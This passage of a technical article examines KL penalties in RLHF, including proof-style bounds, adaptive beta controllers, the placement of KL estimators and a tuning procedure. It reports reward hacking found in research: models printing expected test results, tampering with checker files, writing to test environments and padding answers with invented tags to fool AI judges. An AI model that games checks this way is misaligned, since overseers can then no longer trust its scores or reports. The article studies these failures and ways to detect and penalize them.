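More training on the same checker doesn't help, because the swap works for a record of any length. For the same reason, an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every possible division, so some monitors may still work. Someone who reads a program may well notice that it just prints the expected test results, but they would be using knowledge of programming that the checker's rewards don't contain.

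A KL penalty is subject to the same limits, because it depends only on the policy and the reference. It bounds how far the policy moves, but not whether it moves toward right answers or hacks. Under idealized training that starts at the reference, the penalized score never falls, so β times the divergence is at most the rise in the pass rate. If the pass rate goes from 40% to 60% at β = 1, the policy is at most 0.2 nats from the reference. By Pinsker's inequality, the rate of hacks has changed by at most 32 percentage points, so the 20-point improvement could consist entirely of right answers or entirely of hacks.

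Training by small gradient steps, unlike the exact optimum q_β, can change the odds between right answers and hacks. In Moya and colleagues' simplest case, with one right answer, one hack, one rejected answer and no KL penalty, training increases the odds of the right answer over the hack if the right answer starts out more likely, and decreases them if the hack does.

They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to a rule, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right. They then *audited* accepted answers, revealing whether each was right, and used the results to push the policy away from hacks without slowing the rise in the pass rate. Accuracy was 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer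 and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The task is artificial and the hints made cheating easier, but the result fits the theory, since the audits supplied information that the checker couldn't. In an ordinary training run, auditing even a quarter of accepted answers would require a huge number of labels.

### What can still be promised

Without a bound on the error, no finite β can guarantee that training won't lower the true reward. Any policy that differs from the reference makes some answers more likely, and if the true reward is −1 for those answers and 0 for all others, that policy does worse than the reference.

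A designer can still promise a limit on how often things happen. Take any class of outputs, including one that nobody has thought of, and suppose the reference policy produces it with probability ε. If the trained policy produces it with probability x, then

x·log(x/ε) + (1 − x)·log[(1 − x)/(1 − ε)] ≤ KL,

because sorting outputs into two groups can't increase the divergence between two policies. The largest x that satisfies this is the most common the class can have become. The proxy doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit holds however wrong the proxy is.

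| KL (nats) | Highest possible share, ε = 1% | Highest possible share, ε = 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 36% | 16% |
| 6 | 100% | 72% |

For a rare class, this bound is much tighter than Pinsker's inequality, which would allow a rise of 22 percentage points at a KL divergence of 0.1 nats. But at the divergences that many RLHF runs reach, this bound guarantees almost nothing.

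The limit applies to an average over prompts. A policy that has moved 0.1 nats on average may have moved 10 nats on 1% of prompts and not at all on the rest, so a designer who worries about particular prompts needs a separate limit for each one.

To turn a limit on how often bad outputs occur into a limit on harm, we also need to know how bad an output can be. At a divergence of 0.1 nats, a class that started at one output in 10,000 could reach 2.3% of outputs. If each one does at most 100 points more harm than an ordinary answer, the loss from that class is at most about 2.3 points per answer on average. Without a limit on the harm each output can do, we can't limit the loss at any divergence above zero.

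## How is the strength set in practice?

Training teams usually try several values of the penalty coefficient β and keep the one that works best, or they choose a target KL divergence and let an algorithm find the β that produces it. They rarely derive β from an estimate of the reward's error. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty toward a reference policy as the regularizer, and many alternatives appear with one generation of models and disappear with the next.

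### Holding KL near a target

At each step, the adaptive controller that Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks calculates the relative error

e = (measured KL − target)/target,

limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and sets

new β = β × (1 + 0.1·e).

The table follows four steps with a target of 6 nats and a starting β of 0.1.

| Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | Error after the limit | New β |
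| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.0980 |
| 5.4 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.0970 |
| 6.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0980 |
| 9.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.1000 |

Doubling β takes at least 35 steps, so the controller can react too late. If KL stays well below the target for the first 100 steps, β falls to 13% of its starting value. If KL then overshoots the target, β takes about another 100 steps to return to that value. Something similar may have happened in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), where the reward fell partway through a PPO run with an adaptive penalty that started at 0.05. The paper attributes the drop to the policy having moved so far that the KL term dominated the reward.

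In open-source versions of the controller, such as PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* and OpenDILab's *kl controller*, the user sets a starting coefficient, a target KL and a *horizon*, which controls how quickly β changes.

The controller adjusts β automatically, but the designer must still choose the target. The controller has no access to the true reward, so it will hold a policy at 6 nats whether the proxy is excellent or worthless. A sensible target also depends on answer length. Ziegler and colleagues' style continuations were 24 tokens long, so 6 nats allowed 0.25 nats per token. For a 1,000-token answer, the same target allows only 0.006 nats per token.

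### Published values

Published coefficients differ by a factor of several hundred. Among the older examples, *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched over starting coefficients of 0.2 to 0.4 for an adaptive controller. It discarded runs with a final KL above 20, because higher values tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

Two more recent papers study mathematical reasoning with automatic checkers. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters at four values of β. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at one value.

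| Source | Reward | β | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 (history) | Reward model, style | Adaptive | Targets of 6 and 10 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 (history) | Reward model, summaries | 0.1 and 0.03 | Not targeted |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, 2023 (history) | Reward model | Adaptive, from 0.05 | |
| *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, 2024 (history) | Style classifiers | Adaptive, from 0.2–0.4 | At most 20 |
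| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Math checker | 0.5 | |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Math checker | 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 | |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025, asynchronous training | Puzzle and math checkers | 0.005 | |
| Raychev and colleagues, 2026 | AI judge, stories | 0.002 to 0.1 | Within about 1 |
| *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026 | Reward model | No explicit penalty in its own method | 32.5 at peak gold score |

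These are research experiments, mostly on small models, so they are weak evidence of what the largest developers use. They also show that it is hard to tell from β alone how far a policy will move from the reference. If a proxy scaled to variance 1 were normally distributed, the optimal policy would be 1/(2β²) nats from the reference. With Ziegler and colleagues' coefficients for summaries, that distance would be 50 and 556 nats, whereas staying at 6 nats would take a β of 0.29. With coefficients that small, the length of training probably limits the policy at least as much as the penalty does.

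### Why the same β can mean different things

Rescaling the reward changes the effective penalty, and some algorithms rescale it separately for each prompt. The standard version of GRPO divides the rewards for a group of answers to one prompt by their standard deviation. For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is 0.5 if half the answers pass and about 0.1 if 1% pass. If the penalty is not divided too, a β of 0.05 is equivalent to a penalty of 0.025 points of the original reward per nat in the first case and about 0.005 in the second. The penalty is therefore weakest relative to the reward when very few or nearly all answers pass. If the penalty is included in the reward before the division, both are divided by the same number, so their relative weight doesn't change.

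How the code handles length matters even more. The KL divergence of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens. Lambert's example code sums the log ratios, but some code averages them. For answers of 1,000 tokens, a β of 0.05 on the average equals a β of 0.00005 on the sum. If the average is part of the reward, a policy can also lower the penalty by adding predictable tokens on which it barely differs from the reference.

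The last difference is where the code puts the penalty. Summing over every possible answer is impossible, so training estimates the divergence from sampled answers. Writing ℓ for log[q(y)/p(y)], the common estimators are

- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ℓ²/2
- k3 = exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

k1 and k3 both equal the KL divergence on average, and k3 is usually less noisy when the policies are close. But training follows the gradient of the penalty, which can be wrong even when the estimate is good. The gradient of KL(q‖p) is the average of ℓ·∇log q(y) over answers from the current policy. If the code subtracts an estimator from the reward, the estimator itself multiplies ∇log q(y). If the code adds the estimator to the loss and differentiates it, the multiplier is its derivative with respect to ℓ.

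| Estimator and placement | Multiplier | Average effect | Result in Shah and colleagues' runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 in the reward | ℓ | Correct KL penalty | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | None, because ∇log q(y) averages to zero | Sometimes unstable |
| k2 in the loss | ℓ | Correct KL penalty | Not tested |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − exp(−ℓ) | Penalty on KL(p‖q) instead | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ | Wrong gradient | Partial or complete collapse |

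A likely reason for the collapse is that k3 is positive whether an answer has become more common or rarer. Subtracting it therefore lowers the reward for answers that have become rarer, which makes them rarer still.

Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same average gradient when the samples come from the current policy. Their proof treats a whole answer as one action, but code that squares each token's log ratio separately ignores how an early token affects the divergence of later ones. In their experiments, k1 in the loss was nearly indistinguishable from no penalty, even at β = 0.5. k2 held the policy closer to the reference than k3 did.

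GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which matters for rare flaws. Its multiplier, 1 − exp(−ℓ), never exceeds 1, however much more likely training makes an answer, whereas the intended KL penalty's multiplier, ℓ, keeps growing. For an answer 100 times as likely as under the reference, the multipliers are 0.99 and 4.6. For the earlier flaw, which affects one answer in 10,000 and earns 5 extra points, the optimal policy at β = 1 shows the flaw in 1.5% of outputs under the intended KL penalty and in about 80% under a penalty on KL(p‖q). This calculation treats the answer as a single choice. The gap narrows when the change is spread over many tokens, because the two multipliers are nearly equal for small changes.

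Shah and colleagues also found that k1 in the reward led to better models. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model trained this way scored on average 6% higher on mathematics than with k3 in the loss, and 19% higher on science questions outside the training task. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. The experiments used an exact checker, so these gains don't measure protection against reward error.

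A published β is therefore hard to reuse without knowing the reward's scale, how length was handled, which KL estimator was used, and where it was applied. The measured KL per answer is easier to compare, though it also depends on the task and the training method.

### Adapting β in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward to rescale, but its β still affects both the initial size of the gradient and how soon it shrinks. For a pair of answers, let M be how much more the log probability of the preferred answer has risen, relative to the reference, than that of the other answer. The size of the gradient is proportional to β/(1 + exp(βM)). At the start, M is zero, so doubling β doubles the gradient. As M grows, the gradient shrinks, and with a larger β it does so at a smaller M. A larger β can therefore move the policy away from the reference faster early in training, even though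 it favors a policy closer to the reference in the long run.

*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) adjusts β with two loops. The slow loop, which resembles Ziegler and colleagues' controller, multiplies β by exp(0.01·e), where e is the relative error of a smoothed KL. The fast loop temporarily multiplies β by 1 + 4H, where H measures the entropy of the current batch, so that uncertain examples get larger updates. The KL target is 0.04, about 150 times smaller than Ziegler and colleagues' 6 nats, but the paper doesn't specify whether it is per token or per answer. If it is a per-token average, it amounts to 8 nats for a 200-token answer.

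The adaptive method beat a fixed β in 86% of comparisons. It also won about 78% of comparisons with two other adaptive methods: Beta-DPO, which responds to the margins in each batch, and Epsilon-DPO, which controls KL through perturbations. However, the runs used only about 300 preference pairs, 120 steps and one random seed. One AI judge preferred the new method to the other two adaptive methods 91% of the time, but the other judge did so only 64% of the time. The best fixed β was 0.2, the highest value tested, while the adaptive method could raise β to 2.0 even before the fast loop increased it further. Some of its advantage could therefore come from using a larger β rather than from adapting it.

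On a set of safety prompts, the adaptive model won only 30.5% of comparisons with the untrained model. The controller held β to its KL target, but this didn't ensure that the preferences being learned were good for safety.

### Training without a penalty

Many teams drop the KL penalty when a program checks the answers. Ackermann and colleagues cite the GLM-4.5 and Olmo reports as examples, but note that the Kimi team kept the penalty for stability. Liu and colleagues report that DAPO, a training method for rule-based rewards, recommends removing the penalty, while ProRL, a project on unusually long runs, keeps it and periodically resets the reference policy.

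The simplest reason to drop the penalty is that an accurate checker leaves little reward error to guard against. In Shah and colleagues' ordinary training runs, lower values of β gave higher accuracy in both stable setups. Ackermann and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school math with a rule-based reward, and it reached 52.1% accuracy without a penalty and 44.2% with a tuned one. The difference was negligible for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which reached 72.9% without a penalty and 72.4% with one.

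Another reason applies when the reward is pass-or-fail. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β), which is 28 at β = 0.3 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A prompt that the reference policy passes 5% of the time would pass 60% of the time at β = 0.3 and 99.9% at β = 0.1. In both cases, the share of passing answers that are wrong is the same as under the reference policy. So at the optimum, a small β barely restrains the policy, and a large β limits right answers as much as wrong ones that pass.

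Even a small penalty can stabilize training. Shah and colleagues tested asynchronous training, where the model learns from answers it generated several updates earlier. This saves time but can make training unstable. A β of 0.005, with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty.

Without a penalty, teams rely on the checker's accuracy, limits on each update, and stopping before the model finds serious flaws in the checker. They may also benefit from training on the model's own samples, as reinforcement learning does. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal showing that, among policies that solve a new task, such training tends to find ones close to the starting model.

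These safeguards depend on the checker. Arunkumar and colleagues propose auditing it before training by writing explanations of known quality, including partial and padded ones, and measuring how often the checker prefers the worse of two. A checker that looked only at the final decision did so 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. The model didn't hack this checker during training, but it learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps because every answer earned the same reward. The worst cases were checkers that overrated something the model could easily do more of. One that rewarded padding erred 20.8% of the time, less than the 30.8% of a checker with heavy random noise, so the direction of a checker's errors matters as well as their frequency. The audit predicted the kind of failure better than its size, which varied between replications.

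### What happens when the checker can be exploited

Few experiments vary β with a checker that the model can exploit. Li and colleagues did so with their tiny multiplication model, in the case where each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. Without a penalty, training reduced the share of wrong answers among accepted ones. Raising β to 0.3 kept that share at its starting value, as the formula for the optimal policy predicts, and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. They conclude that the penalty helps only if that share is lower in the reference policy than it would be after training without the penalty.

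This fits Ackermann and colleagues' result with a weak AI judge, where a KL penalty kept a 1.5-billion-parameter model from collapsing. In the failed runs, models got undeserved high scores from the judge by using excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which the reference policy would rarely have written. The penalty helped a half-billion-parameter model much less, raising accuracy from 20.7% to 24.2%.

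Penalizing detected exploits can work better than restraining all change in the policy. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses number puzzles in which a model can earn the reward by editing the files that check its solution. The designer can detect this tampering simply by comparing the files, without knowing whether each solution is right. All the interventions tested held hacking below 20%, but only penalizing tampering and removing hacks from the starting data preserved performance on the real task. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on other programming tests, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another.

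*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) varied the strength of a penalty on hacks in coding tasks where models could write to the test environment. Doubling the coefficient from 1 to 2 cut the hack rate from 84.0% to 24.9%, but further increases had little effect. In a version that subtracted a fixed amount, accuracy peaked at a coefficient of 2 and declined at 5, so too strong a penalty can harm performance here as well. Neither method can penalize an exploit it doesn't detect.

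Even an exact checker can reward the wrong balance of skills. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition math without regularization. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group of questions and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. Both changes are small, but a single average would have hidden them.

### A tuning procedure

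The following procedure combines these practices with the earlier results on overoptimization. It requires a better measure of quality than the proxy.

1. Normalize the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 over reference outputs, as Ziegler and colleagues did, and record how the code calculates and places the KL term. This makes values of β easier to compare between runs. It doesn't correct any reward error, and because it pools prompts, the reward's spread can still differ greatly from one prompt to another.

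2. Hold out a costlier evaluation that never supplies training rewards, such as expert review or a stronger judge with access to reference answers. Ziegler and colleagues warn against evaluating a model with the same labelers who trained its reward model, because good scores may only show that the model has learned their quirks. A stronger judge can share the proxy's mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a useful extra measurement: of the rubric criteria that the training judge has newly credited since training began, how many does a panel of stronger judges reject? Even with their strong training judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% on medical questions.

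3. Train at several values of β, or save checkpoints from a single run. Checkpoints are cheaper, but a penalty can also change which policies training passes through. Halving β roughly quadruples the final divergence in the Gaussian case, so a grid with factors of two is fine enough to begin with. Random seeds can matter more than the difference between neighboring values. Two of Arunkumar and colleagues' runs on the exact reward ended at 0.838 and 0.905, while the standard error of the first score was only 0.019. Repeating the most promising settings is therefore worth the cost.

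4. Plot the held-out score against KL, using fresh answers from each checkpoint and k1 summed over each answer. KL is cheap to measure: in the Gaussian case, 400 answers estimate a divergence of 6 nats with a standard error of about 0.17. The held-out score is much noisier. A win rate near 50% over 400 comparisons has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. It can also miss flaws that are rare but serious.

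5. Stop before the peak. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best-looking one would appear about 3.8 points better than it really was. The peak is also too flat to locate precisely. On Gao and colleagues' curves, stopping at half the peak's KL loses only 5% to 9% of the gain. If the full gain is 20 points, that is a loss of 1 to 1.8 points, less than one standard error. A sensible rule is to choose the smallest KL whose score is within one standard error of the best, then evaluate that checkpoint on new prompts. For example, if win rates at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 nats are 56%, 60%, 62%, 61% and 55%, the rule chooses 2 nats.

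Li and colleagues used a similar rule for learning rates, choosing the smallest one whose checker reward was nearly the best. The rule excluded the tripled learning rate described earlier, which earned almost the same checker reward but made wrong answers far more common among accepted ones.

6. Refresh the labels before going further. Ziegler and colleagues recommend working in batches: train the policy on a fixed reward model, collect labels on the new policy's outputs, retrain the reward model on all the data, and repeat. (The best outputs to label depend on which errors are likely.) The new reward model may have a different scale and a different peak, so the designer has to normalize it again and repeat the search. New labels also don't fix bad labeling. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout training for their summaries, but this made quality control harder, and they failed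 to notice that labelers were rewarding copying.
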